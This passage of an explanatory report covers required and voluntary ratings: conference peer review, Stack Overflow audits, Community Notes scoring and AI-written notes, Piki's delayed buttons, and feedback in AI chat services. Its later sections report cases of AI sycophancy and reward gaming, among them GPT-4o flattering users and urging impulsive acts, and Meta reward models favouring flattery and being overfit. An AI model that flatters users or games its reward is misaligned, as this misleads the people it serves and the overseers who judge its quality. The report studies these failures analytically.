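The novices' high ratings at ICML may partly reflect a preference for long reviews. Their reviews were about two-thirds longer than those of the main pool and were rated 0.18 points higher on a scale from 1 to 3, or 9% of the scale's range. At NeurIPS, padding alone raised ratings by about 8% of the range. However, the scales aren't strictly comparable, the padded reviews had grown by much more than two-thirds, and the novices may well have used the extra space to say something useful.

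Authors are even less reliable judges of the reviews they receive. Goldberg and colleagues found that authors rated reviews recommending rejection 1.4 points lower, on average, than reviews recommending acceptance. The comparison controlled for the reviews' length and for their quality as judged by people who hadn't written the paper. Suppose two equally good reviewers handle five papers each, and one recommends accepting four while the other recommends accepting one. With a gap of 1.4 points, the lenient reviewer's average rating from authors would be 0.84 points higher. A conference that rewarded reviewers for high ratings from authors would therefore give them an incentive to be lenient.

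People also disagreed about the quality of the same review 28% to 32% of the time, about as often as reviewers disagree about papers. This makes EMNLP's narrow criteria easier to understand, because anyone can check whether someone submitted a review, while penalizing reviewers based on one area chair's opinion of a review's quality would punish many honest ones.

### Are reviews getting worse?

Complaints about bad reviews are common and not new. Synced reported that in 2020 a Google engineer joked on Twitter about a one-sentence review that broke off at "Th". CVPR's organizers cited worsening reviews as a reason for the conference's 2025 rules.

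Kuznetsov, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?*, looked for this decline in the reviews themselves. They took random samples of about 1,000 reviews from each round of reviewing at NeurIPS, ACL Rolling Review and ICLR, another large machine learning conference. Because the review forms had changed over the years, they used an LLM to break each review into separate points. They then averaged six measures into one score:

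- the length of the review
- the number of separate points it makes
- the number of requests, such as asking for more details
- the number of references to particular sections, figures or lines of the paper
- how easily the authors could act on the criticisms, as scored by an AI model
- how clearly the criticisms relate to specific parts of the paper, as scored by an AI model

Neither the median score nor the scores of the worst 10% of reviews declined consistently at any of the three venues. The lowest score went to a 2019 ICLR review whose entire text was "I will add it tomorrow". The reviewer rated the paper just above the acceptance threshold, and its authors thanked the reviewer.

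The score is a reasonable proxy for what people think of a review. Its correlation with human ratings was 0.6 on one set of ratings and between 0.5 and 0.8 on another, where the raters weren't the papers' authors. However, none of the six measures checks whether the reviewer is right. Padding raises the first, as Kuznetsov and colleagues acknowledge, and a chatbot can easily produce a review full of separate points, requests and line numbers, so the score might go up if more reviewers were delegating their reviews to chatbots.

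The public data could also hide a decline. ICLR publishes all its reviews, but NeurIPS publishes reviews of rejected papers only if the authors agree. ACL Rolling Review releases only reviews of accepted papers, and only if both the authors and the reviewer consent. A reviewer who resented having to review and wrote a hasty one might well refuse consent.

For the same reason, the study can't show what effect required reviewing had at NeurIPS. The conference's public data begin in 2021, a year after it first required authors to be available to review. The score rose in 2025, when NeurIPS introduced its new penalties, but Kuznetsov and colleagues say the increase may be too small to matter, and their measures can't show what caused it.

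Complaints could multiply even if reviews stayed equally good. Suppose each paper gets four reviews and 5% of reviews are terrible. Given the number of papers NeurIPS received, that would be about 1,900 terrible reviews in 2020 and about 4,300 in 2025. The chance that a given paper gets at least one would be 19% in both years, but more than twice as many people would have a terrible review to complain about online in 2025.

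### Reviewing one's competitors

Required reviewers have a reason to mark down the papers they review, because their own papers are in the same competition. At a conference as large as NeurIPS, marking down all of them would barely help. NeurIPS 2025 rejected about 16,300 papers, so even if it had a fixed number of places, getting one more paper rejected would free one place for all of those to compete for. The organizers also say that space played a negligible role in their decisions. If so, rejecting one paper doesn't help another.

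The incentive is stronger when the other paper is a direct rival, for example because it presents the same idea. Conferences make reviewers more likely to get rival papers by matching papers to reviewers whose past papers have similar text. This is a good way to find experts, but the person who knows most about a paper's topic may also have the most to lose if it succeeds.

None of the studies of author-reviewers measured how often they mark down competing papers. Author-reviewers and invited reviewers gave similar scores at NIPS 2016, but this is only weak evidence that marking down isn't widespread, because many invited reviewers also submit papers, so both groups probably contained competitors. An average would also hide a reviewer who scored four papers fairly and marked down the fifth. A better test would compare the scores each reviewer gives to close rivals and to unrelated papers,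 or the scores they give in years when they have submitted a paper and in years when they haven't.

Organizers have also found signs of reviewers helping their friends. Many conferences let reviewers bid for the papers they would like to review, and members of a collusion ring can bid for one another's papers. In 2025, NeurIPS relied less on bids and more on automatic matching because it had evidence that some people were not acting in good faith. Its organizers think the greater use of automatic matching made the reviews noisier in other ways.

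Some reviewers at NeurIPS 2025 also raised their scores to end a long argument with the authors, then stayed silent or critical in private discussion with the area chair. The organizers attribute this to fatigue, since authors now put more effort into contesting their reviews.

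## Moderation work as a condition of taking part

Like machine learning conferences, Wikipedia requires some contributors to review other people's submissions. The "Did you know" section of its main page presents facts from new or recently expanded articles. Editors nominate the articles, and another editor has to check each nomination. Anyone who has already made five nominations must review someone else's for each further one they make. When too many nominations are waiting, editors who have made at least 20 must review two for each new one.

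The reviewer checks that the article is new enough, long enough and neutral, that it cites its sources without copying their wording, and that a source supports the featured fact. Reviewers choose which nomination to check, so someone in a hurry can pick a short article with few sources. Other editors look at the nomination again before it reaches the main page and may catch a careless approval. But there seem to be no published figures on how many errors these reviews miss, how long they take or how they compare with voluntary reviews.

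Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and Community Notes check their reviewers more systematically, but only Community Notes requires people to review in order to contribute.

| | What people must judge | What they get for it | How the platform checks them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia, "Did you know" | One nomination for each of their own, after the first five | Their own nomination can go ahead | Other editors look at the nomination again |
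| Stack Overflow | Nothing, because reviewing is optional | Badges | Posts with known verdicts |
| Community Notes | Other people's notes, until their score reaches five | The right to write notes | Comparison with each note's final status |

### Test posts on Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow gives users with enough reputation points access to queues of new posts and suggested edits, which they can approve or reject. The number of points needed varies across the Stack Exchange network, which includes Stack Overflow. On the network's small Music Fans site, users get access to the first queues at 350 points and to suggested edits at 1,000. Users don't have to review anything to ask or answer a question, so these reviews are not required ratings.

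Stack Overflow reviewers earn a badge after 250 reviews in one queue and another after 1,000. This rewards people who approve everything without reading it, a practice known on the site as robo-reviewing. To catch them, the site mixes in audits, which are test items such as posts that users have already judged to be clearly good or bad.

People who fail several audits in a short time lose access to the queues. The first suspension lasts two days, according to Stack Exchange. Each suspension that starts within 30 days of the end of the last one is twice as long, with no upper limit, so a seventh in a row would last 128 days. After a longer gap, the new suspension is half as long as the last one, but at least two days. Stack Overflow's *Why was I suspended from the Review Queues?* describes a suspension as a temporary hold that gives people time to learn, not a penalty. Suspended reviewers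 can still post.

In a question listed under *Questions tagged [banning]*, one user complained that passing audits doesn't make up for failing them. Someone could pass 100 audits after a ban, fail one, and get a longer ban. This is hard on careful people who review a lot, because a reviewer who gets only 1% of audits wrong has a 63% chance of failing at least one in 100.

Some audits are also easy to recognize. A reviewer on Server Fault, another site in the network, wrote in *I know I'm being served an edit review audit when* that the page takes several seconds to load and the edited title contains nonsense phrases. The reviewer rejected such edits almost mechanically. Someone else replied that audits are meant to catch robo-reviewers, and that even an obvious audit can do so. Stack Exchange doesn't appear to have published how often reviewers fail audits, how fast they work or whether audits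 have improved their reviews.

### How Community Notes scores its raters

Community Notes requires newcomers to earn a Rating Impact score of five by rating notes before they can write their own, whereas Wikipedia exempts newcomers from reviewing. In December 2022, Twitter extended its rule to people who had joined before it existed, unless their own notes had already done well enough. BGR's *Twitter's Community Notes Feature Is Getting More Restrictive* quotes the company as saying that the rule had greatly increased average note quality, but the announcement gave no figures.

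Contributors rate a note as Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful, and an algorithm then gives the note a status. Helpful notes appear publicly under the post, Not Helpful ones don't, and the rest stay at "Needs More Ratings". A contributor's Rating Impact goes up when their rating matches the final status and down when it doesn't (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *Auditing the Auditors*). Writers can lose the right to write more notes if three of their last five end up Not Helpful.

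A second score determines whether a person's ratings count when the algorithm makes its final calculation. The 2024 version of Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores* defines it as

rater helpfulness = (s − 10h) / t

Here t is the number of the person's valid ratings and s is how many of them matched the final status. The penalty h is the number of notes they rated Helpful that other raters overwhelmingly marked as harassment or abuse. Ratings count in the final round only if this score is at least 0.66. Someone with 16 matches in 20 valid ratings scores 0.8 and passes. If they also rated one abusive note Helpful, their score would drop to 0.3, below the threshold.

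A rating is valid only if the person made it within 48 hours of the note's creation and, in most cases, before the note first got a status. Otherwise people could build up a good record by copying the known result on old notes. But the rule also encourages people to guess early what others will think. Because notes that never get a status don't affect the score, the safest way to reach five points is to rate only notes with an obvious outcome.

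The score detects random clicking better than habitual clicking. Someone who picks Helpful or Not Helpful by tossing a coin has about a 6% chance of reaching 0.66 with 20 valid ratings, and a 50% chance with one valid rating, the minimum.

Someone could pass by rating every note Helpful without reading it. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* analyzed notes from September 2025 to March 2026 and found that about 71% of those that got a final verdict were Helpful. A person who rated a typical selection of these notes Helpful would therefore score about 0.71. If each match adds a point to Rating Impact and each miss takes one away, they would also earn the right to write notes after about 12 ratings. The penalty for rating abusive notes Helpful offers some protection, since one such rating among 100 valid ratings would lower the score to 0.61.

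### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes doesn't simply count votes, because a large group with one political view could then outvote everyone else. It looks for notes that people who usually disagree both find helpful, an approach called bridging. Its model treats each rating as

rating = μ + h + i + f × g

where Helpful counts as 1, Somewhat Helpful as 0.5 and Not Helpful as 0. The baseline μ is the same for all ratings, and h is how generous the rater usually is. The rater's viewpoint is f, and g is how strongly the note appeals to one viewpoint over the other. The algorithm works out the viewpoints from past ratings, and in practice they closely follow the political left and right. What remains is i, the note's helpfulness to people in general. In the version that Alimohammadi and colleagues describe, a note needs an i of at least 0.4 to appear publicly.

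Suppose 16 people on the left (f = −1) and 4 on the right (f = +1) rate two notes. The baseline is 0.3 and nobody is unusually generous.

| | Left rates Helpful | Right rates Helpful | Overall | g | i |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Note A | 16 of 16 | 0 of 4 | 80% | −0.5 | 0.20 |
| Note B | 12 of 16 | 3 of 4 | 75% | 0 | 0.45 |

Note A gets more votes, but the model attributes most of its support to politics, so only Note B appears. The real algorithm also pulls all its estimates toward zero, so in practice a note needs about ten ratings to reach the threshold.

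This makes it hard for one side to get a note rated Helpful, but not necessarily to make one lose that status. Columbia Journalism Review describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to downvote a note on one of its posts. The note had reached Helpful status within about three hours and lost it after about a day. The timing suggests that the campaign worked, although notes also lose Helpful status without a campaign.

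Bridging is less effective against careless raters because their ratings don't follow political lines. The generosity term h absorbs much of the effect of someone who rates everything Helpful, but random ratings pull every note's score toward the middle. If attentive raters on both sides rate a note Helpful 80% of the time, its i is 0.5 in the example above and the note appears. If half of all ratings are coin tosses, the overall share falls to 65%, i falls to 0.35, and the note stays hidden. More ratings from the same mix of people wouldn't help. So careless rating probably hides good notes more often than it promotes bad ones, unless the 0.66 cut-off removes the careless raters.

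### Signs of conformity

Alimohammadi and colleagues argue that rewarding people for matching the final status teaches them to vote with the majority. They used public data to compare ratings from before and after October 1, 2022, just after the requirement began. The share of raters on the minority side fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and the remaining minority raters moved closer to the center. Among 1,202 people who were active in both periods, the correlation between their actual ratings and those predicted by their viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53. The share of attention that minority raters gave to controversial notes also fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to everyone else.

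We would expect this if people were trying to protect their scores, but a lot else changed around the same time. Twitter relaxed its definition of a helpful note, and in October it began showing notes to all its users in the United States. These changes could have affected which notes people saw and how they judged them. The requirement also covered only new contributors until December, so people who had joined earlier could still write notes without earning a score. Alimohammadi and colleagues found that raters who were active before October 1 had shifted further toward the majority side by January than those who joined later. They see this as a reaction to the new rule, but only the newcomers had been subject to it from the start.

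One of the study's results also fits poorly with its explanation. The algorithm's errors in predicting the next week's ratings rose by 76%, but if people had started voting for an outcome they could foresee, their ratings should arguably have become easier to predict. A mix of new raters and new topics could explain the rise at least as well.

The researchers propose giving more weight to people whose ratings the model predicts well, whether or not they agree with the majority. That would protect consistent dissenters, but it could also give more weight to someone who rates everything Helpful, since those ratings are quite predictable too.

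### Notes by AI, ratings by people

In June 2025, *Scaling human judgment in Community Notes* (2025) proposed letting both people and language models write notes, but only people rate them. X announced such a system the next month. X said in a statement, quoted in The Week's *A new era for fact checking on social media* (2025), that feedback from raters could help develop more accurate and less biased AI.

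*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), by X's own Community Notes team, describes a system in which AI writers must pass automatic checks on 50 practice notes but don't have to rate anything first. At least 95% of these notes must have working links, at least 98% must be free of harassment, and a model trained on past ratings must score enough of them well.

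After that, X labels their notes as AI-generated and shows them to the same raters as everyone else's. The number of notes an AI writer can submit depends on its hit rate, which is the number of Helpful notes minus the number of Not Helpful ones, divided by the total. Notes that few people have rated don't count. An AI with 15 Helpful and 5 Not Helpful notes out of 100 has a hit rate of 10% and can submit 50 notes a day. At 20%, it can submit 500.

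X's own AI writer relies on raters' judgments at almost every stage. A version of its Grok model drafts notes after being trained on data about which notes people had found helpful. Another predicts whether raters will like a draft and filters out weak ones, much as a reward model would. A simpler model then uses incoming ratings to delete notes that are unlikely to succeed. It can do this after only three ratings if its predictions are certain enough, so a few careless raters could occasionally get a good note deleted. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) examines another system X is testing, in which contributors rate an AI's draft and help improve it.

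The main reason to delete notes early is that there aren't enough ratings. R Street Institute found that 79.5% of human notes and 71.5% of AI notes were stuck at "Needs More Ratings", though some of these had plenty of ratings, all from one side. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites a finding that 91% of posts with a proposed note never show one. X had about 1.3 million contributors in November 2025, but ISD's *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) reports that the volume of ratings had been roughly flat for two years. The requirement can't do much to fix the shortage, because people can stop rating once they have earned the right to write. None of these studies separates the ratings of people working toward five points from those of everyone else.

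### Are the AI notes better?

The R Street Institute found that 18.0% of AI notes reached Helpful status, compared with 8.9% of human notes. But AI writers mostly chose from posts that users had already flagged, while human writers could write about any post.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. The human notes did better, with 18.0% becoming Helpful compared with 13.1% of the AI's. The human success rate was twice the rate R Street Institute found for human notes in general, which suggests that much of the AI's advantage in the larger study came from the choice of posts.

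Li and Bakker's comparison has the opposite problem. Their AI could write a note only after enough users had flagged a post, so on posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first and had more time to collect ratings. They therefore recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then scored slightly higher (0.21 compared with 0.18). People who rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post gave them the same rating 71% of the time, preferred the AI note 15.8% of the time and the human note 13.2%.

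That AI writer used GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, and AI notes have since become far more common. Miller and colleagues report that in June 2026, X's own writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that became Helpful, while using only 22% of ratings. DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, points out that X runs the six AI writers that dominate the program. X now writes many of the notes in a system it set up to let users do the fact-checking, although users still decide which notes appear.

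All these results measure what raters like. None of the three comparisons of AI and human notes had independent fact-checkers judge whether the notes were true. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found 97% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate, but that was before AI writers joined.

The reasons raters gave for their ratings suggest that the advantage of Li and Bakker's AI notes was mostly in presentation. Raters praised the sources and neutral language of AI notes more often than those of human notes. But when they criticized a note, they called it incorrect about equally often whether an AI or a person had written it (24.0% and 22.6% of the time). They were much more likely to say that a note wasn't needed if an AI had written it, often because the AI had corrected a joke.

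## Ratings inside apps and AI chat services

Users of Piki, a music discovery app, must keep rating for as long as they use it, whereas Community Notes contributors can stop once they have earned the right to write notes. Piki plays 30-second clips of music videos, and each clip loops until the listener taps "dislike", "like" or "super-like". If the listener closes the app, the same clip is still there when they return. Piki has no search bar, so rating the current song is the only way to hear another one.

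*Interface Design to Mitigate Inflation in Recommender Systems* (Shahout, Peisakhovsky and colleagues, 2023) uses Piki's records to study how people rate under this rule. The rule removes one kind of selection, because everyone who hears a song and keeps using the app has rated it, but there is still selection in who hears the song. Piki picks some songs to suit the listener and others at random, and the songs picked to suit the listener get higher ratings. A song's average therefore depends partly on how Piki chose its audience.

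The rule also doesn't ensure that people listen. Until early 2021, about 10% of Piki users liked every song they heard. A few may have been easy to please, but tapping "like" was also a quick way to get to the next clip. Some users had chosen to receive small payments for their ratings, which gave them another reason to hurry. In the forced-answering experiments, people who had nothing to say typed something short or meaningless, but a careless "like" on Piki looks the same as an honest one.

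### Why high ratings say so little

Rating inflation means that nearly everything gets a good rating, so good ratings no longer distinguish the best options from the others. It is also common where ratings are voluntary. Shahout and colleagues cite research showing that most sellers and freelancers on online marketplaces get positive ratings the vast majority of the time. They also cite a study of a restaurant platform by Aziz and colleagues, which found that inflated ratings led people to try fewer new restaurants and concentrated sales on popular ones.

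When ratings are voluntary, a missing rating can also be informative. Shahout and colleagues describe work on eBay by Nosko and Tadelis, who found that a missing rating is a sign of a worse sale. Suppose two sellers each make 100 sales. One gets 60 ratings, 57 of them positive, and the other gets 30 ratings, 29 of them positive. The second seller looks slightly better as a percentage of ratings, with 97% positive compared with 95%. But as a percentage of sales, the first seller has 57% positive and the second 29%. Piki's rule gives up this information because dissatisfied listeners can't skip the rating. It gains something only if those listeners tap "dislike" instead of "like".

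Piki ratings also vary more with the person than with the song. Shahout and colleagues scored a dislike as 0, a like as 1 and a super-like as 2, then predicted each rating from the person's average rating of other songs and the song's average rating from other people. The predicted rating rose by 0.279 when the person's average was one standard deviation higher, and by 0.114 when the song's average was one standard deviation higher.

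The whole model, which also included a few other factors, explained only 22% of the variation in ratings. The rest includes both random tapping and ordinary differences in musical taste, so we can't tell from these numbers how much of it is noise.

When each song has few ratings, averaging doesn't remove much of the effect of raters' generosity. With about 16 ratings per song, a song's average was more closely related to how generous its raters were than to what other people thought of it. With roughly twice as many ratings, the two relationships were about equally strong. Correcting for each person's generosity, as Piech and colleagues did with peer grades, should therefore help.

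### Making people wait before they can answer

On February 21, 2021, Piki stopped letting people rate a song immediately. The dislike button became active after 3 seconds, the like button after 6, and the super-like button, which saves a song to the person's playlist, after 12. The delays were meant to get people to give each song a chance, and to save it only if they had spent some time on it.

Shahout and colleagues compared the six months before the change with the six months after. The share of people who liked everything fell from about 10% to about 3%, and dislikes became more common. Ratings also became more informative about songs, with the figure rising from 0.065 to the 0.114 given above. The influence of the rater's own habits hardly changed.

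The users also changed between the two periods, which is the usual weakness of before-and-after studies. The data cover 396 people before the change and 1,071 after it, and the average number of ratings per person fell from about 356 to 94. The shorter records probably don't explain the drop in people who liked everything, since it is easier to like 94 songs in a row than 356. But the newcomers may have been pickier.

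Piki then ran a randomized trial in which only the delay on the like button varied:

| | 3-second delay | 6-second delay | 9-second delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Users | 429 | 331 | 408 |
| Ratings per user | 285 | 235 | 228 |
| Extra wait to like instead of dislike | 0 seconds | 3 seconds | 6 seconds |
| Extra wait to super-like instead of like | 9 seconds | 6 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Rise in rating for a song one standard deviation more popular | 0.132 | 0.149 | 0.168 |

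Likes became less common as the delay grew, but this time people mostly replaced them with super-likes. The fourth row of the table suggests that they did so because someone who has already waited 9 seconds for the like button needs to wait only 3 more for a super-like. Changing the delay for one answer changes how often people give the others, even if their opinion of the music stays the same.

A delay also doesn't make careless raters attentive. Someone who taps the first button that works would have liked everything under some layouts, and would dislike everything under Piki's new one. The fall from 10% to 3% is only in the share of people who like everything, so it doesn't show that the other 7% started listening.

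Individual ratings were slightly but significantly more informative with the 9-second delay than with the 3-second one, but when the researchers looked at songs' average scores, they found no significant differences between the groups. People with longer delays also seem to have rated fewer songs, although a few very active users could account for this. The trial had no group without a delay and no group that could skip songs without rating them, so we don't know whether Piki's ratings are better or worse than voluntary ones would be.

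Changing the wording of the answers may be an easier remedy, since it takes raters no extra time and doesn't make one answer slower to give than another. Shahout and colleagues cite an experiment by Garg and Johari on an online labor market, where replacing numbers with mostly positive adjectives reduced rating inflation and made ratings more informative.

### Which AI ratings are required

AI services ask for ratings in several ways, but few of them withhold much from people who don't answer.

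| Request | If the person doesn't answer | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Midjourney: rank pairs of images | No personalized images | Required for that feature |
| Chat app: choose between two answers | Depends on whether the chat can continue | Nudged, or required if it can't |
| Chatbot Arena: vote for one of two answers | The models' names stay hidden | Optional, with a small nudge |
| Chat app: thumbs up or down | Nothing | Optional |

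Midjourney, an image generator, is the most similar to Piki. Midjourney's *Personalization* says that people can adapt the software to their own taste only after ranking enough pairs of images. When the feature launched, they needed at least 200 ratings or likes, according to The Decoder's *Midjourney's new personalized image feature lets you generate images in your preferred style*. Version 7 required a personalization profile before people could use the model at all, according to *How do I enable Personalization?*, a help page from Midjourney's sister service niji・journey.

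Midjourney's users have a better reason to pay attention than Piki's, because their rankings shape the images they get. Someone who clicks at random gets a profile that doesn't reflect their taste. But Midjourney grants access based on the number of rankings, without checking them, so a person who only wants to try the new version could click through quickly and accept an inaccurate profile. There seem to be no published figures on how carefully people rank.

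Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, is a public site for comparing AI models. People type a question, get answers from two unnamed models and can vote for the better one. Many come to use the models for free, which doesn't require voting. But the site reveals the models' names only after a vote, so anyone who wants to know them has to vote.

WildChat, a collection of chat records, gave people free use of OpenAI's GPT models in exchange for permission to share their conversations, and did not require ratings.

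Most published evidence about AI ratings comes from thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons or from users' follow-up chat messages. It describes people who chose to react, and doesn't show how they would behave if they had to give a rating.

### When ChatGPT learned from thumbs

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive acts. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

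A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how OpenAI trains its models with reinforcement learning, scoring each reply on several things, such as whether it is correct, safe and helpful. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change looked good on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

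OpenAI says that thumbs data "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and likely amplified the sycophancy. OpenAI didn't publish a comparison between versions trained with and without this data, so we can't tell how much of the sycophancy it caused.

It is easier to explain why OpenAI missed the problem. Before a release, the company lets a small number of users try the new model and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how much they use it. If people reward flattery, a flattering model does well in both training and this test. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model based on users' positive signals. It later called this the wrong decision.

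This can happen even when raters are careful. The people who gave a thumbs up may have read every word and liked the reply. Their ratings were a valid measure of enjoyment but a poor measure of whether the reply was good for them.

### Meta's attempt to predict its users' reactions

Meta found similar problems in its AI characters, which people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the characters, developed up to April 2025. The goal was engagement, meaning how many people use the characters and how much, so even success would not have shown that the replies were good in other ways.

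The main training signal came from trained annotators who compared replies. The researchers also built models to predict whether ordinary users would continue the chat within ten minutes of a reply, react to it with a thumb or a heart, or write a comment about it. In a small study, the predictions of continued chats and thumbs-up reactions mostly agreed with the reward model built from annotators' choices, and seemed to be a cheap source of the same information.

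But the researchers concluded that these predictions were unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning. They give four reasons:

- People often skipped the thumbs-up when the model asked a useful clarifying question, and gave it to the final answer instead. The prediction models therefore favored long answers over questions.
- People tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common. The prediction models learned to reward pleasantries and flattery.
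- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differed between tasks, such as romantic role-play and making images. A prediction model could do well by recognizing the task without judging the reply.
- The prediction models relied too much on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

Suppose people give a thumbs-up to 10% of replies in romantic role-play and 2% of replies about images. A model that predicts these ratings can then score a dull romantic reply above an excellent reply about an image. If training only compared replies to the same message, this difference between tasks would cancel out and might not matter. But a chatbot could still raise its score by steering an ordinary conversation toward romance.

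The first two problems arise partly because people choose when to react. If Meta had required a thumbs-up or thumbs-down after every reply, people would also have rated clarifying questions, and the end of a conversation would have counted no more than any other point. But people would still have liked flattery, and they would have had a reason to tap the same thumb every time. None of these studies tested such a requirement.

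A reward model built from user conversations scored the twelfth version's replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50–65% for successful versions. A second reward model, built from internal test chats, did so only 43.7% of the time. In a week-long trial with real users, use per active user fell by 2.9%. The researchers blame overfitting to the reward model and don't say that thumbs ratings caused it. Because of this failure, they now aim to keep such win rates below 65%.

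Meta still uses the users' reactions, now to help choose training examples. A model writes several replies to the same message, and software ranks them, partly by predicted user reactions, and keeps the best one if it is good enough. These predictions can still favor a flattering reply, but the model can't keep adjusting its replies to raise the score, as it can in reinforcement learning.

Meta also tested how much disagreement between annotators matters. Three people judged each pair of replies, and the researchers trained one reward model only on pairs where all three agreed and another on one randomly chosen opinion per pair. Both models were right about 71% of the time when tested on pairs with full agreement, up from 67% before training. But when they were tested on single opinions, the first model showed no improvement and the second improved by only about one percentage point. For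 this task, single opinions were good enough for training but too noisy to measure the improvement. The annotators were paid to judge how engaging a reply was, so the result may not apply to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings or to questions of fact.

### What people write after a bad answer

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down records only that a user found something good or bad. People often say more in their next message, for example by pointing out a mistake or asking for a missing detail. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested whether this kind of feedback can improve a model.

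They took 20,000 exchanges in which someone had been dissatisfied with a reply, and had GPT-4o-mini write a better one. In one version it was given the user's complaint, and in another it was given only the original request. They then trained two small models on the new replies. The results below are for one of these models, Vicuna-7b, using conversations from WildChat. MT-Bench has 80 fairly short questions, each with a follow-up, and WildBench has longer and more complex requests.

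| Training | MT-Bench | WildBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| New replies to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| New replies to requests that led to complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| The same, written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Training Vicuna with the complaints gave its best result on MT-Bench, the easier test, and its worst on WildBench, the harder one, where it did even worse than with no training. Mistral-7B showed the same trade-off with this data. With conversations from Chatbot Arena, complaints again hurt both models on WildBench but helped only Vicuna on MT-Bench. Liu and colleagues suggest that complaints teach a model to guess at unspoken wishes, which hurts its answers when a request already says exactly what the person wants.

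Praise was a worse guide. It was rare, and the messages that led to it were slightly more toxic than average. The researchers read some of them and found people praising a model for answering requests it should have refused. On Chatbot Arena, many of these requests were attempts at jailbreaking, which means persuading a model to ignore its safety rules. Training on praise without checking what prompted it could therefore make a model easier to jailbreak.

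Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that user feedback is useful and that the problem lies in how it is measured. They asked models to revise faulty replies with and without the user's feedback. On real conversations, a larger model fixed the problem in 70% of cases without the feedback and 89% with it. For a smaller model, the figures were 26% and 53%.

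They then looked only at cases where the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem and the other had not. An AI judge, shown both revisions without the feedback, picked the right one in 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. The judge tended to favor improvements in style over corrections of substance. Models also had more trouble judging a correction if they couldn't have made it themselves. Such judges can miss what users' feedback fixed, so developers who rely on them may conclude that the feedback is worthless.

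The judge could also declare a tie, so the 34% isn't quite as bad as it looks. The evidence from real conversations is also unreliable. Another AI model decided which revisions had fixed the problem, and its decisions agreed poorly with a person's (kappa was only 0.24). In a more reliable test, the researchers planted errors in good replies to difficult questions, such as swapping cause and effect. There, kappa was 0.81, and feedback raised the larger model's success rate from 86% to 96%. The judge still picked the right revision only 55% of the time when just one of the two was correct.

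The same test suggests how much a thumbs-down could contribute. Telling the larger model only that its reply was wrong raised its success rate by 3 points, compared with 9 when the feedback explained how to fix the error. For the smaller model, the gains were 10 and 32 points. In both cases, the simpler feedback produced about a third of the gain. The feedback in this test was always correct, unlike real users' ratings.

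The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had models revise replies but didn't train a model on the results, though they expect the benefit to carry over. Liu and colleagues trained models and scored them with AI judges, so the newer criticism could apply to their results. But they used the same judge for both benchmarks, so a bias against feedback would not easily explain why scores rose on one and fell on the other.

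Politeness can also make failures look like successes. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had small models shop in a simulated online store and train every night on the day's apparent successes. In one experiment, a separate model judged success from what simulated customers said. After the first night, three of the five shopping models hardly bought anything, because they had trained on one to three failures that ended with something like "thank you so much for trying". A stricter version ignored reactions without a clear verdict. It kept four of five models close to the performance achieved with the best possible training for two weeks, but they too declined later, when such clear examples were scarce.

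In another test, simulated customers asked for changes to bookings and orders but couldn't see whether the changes had gone through. The software read their reactions correctly, yet 80% of the supposed successes were failures for which customers had thanked the model. Reading the reactions more carefully wouldn't have helped, because the customers didn't know the changes had failed. Real people may be less polite than the simulated customers, but they also often can't tell whether an AI's code or legal advice is right.

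### Careless and dishonest votes on comparison sites

Chatbot Arena turns votes into a public ranking of AI models, using the same formula that reward models use. Developers advertise high rankings, so votes affect companies' reputations and sales, but voters have little reason to be careful.

Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, simulated careless voting by replacing some of 55,000 real votes with random ones. When 10% of the votes were random, one of the three models they followed rose from 39th to 34th place among 64, another fell from 36th to 41st, and the third stayed in 21st.

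Random votes mostly shrink the gaps between models without favoring any of them. If people prefer one model 60% of the time, replacing a tenth of the votes with coin tosses lowers this to 59%. The models probably changed places in the ranking because many had nearly equal scores and few votes (all three together appeared in less than 10% of the comparisons). More votes would help, but the ranking would still be least reliable for models with similar scores.

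Zhao and colleagues point out that nobody knows what share of real votes is careless. Measuring agreement does not easily reveal it, because attentive people disagree too. The researchers gave four motivated computer science students unlimited time to rate answers to open-ended questions on points such as reasoning and organization. The students' agreement, measured by a version of kappa for several raters, never rose above 0.27 and was sometimes negative.

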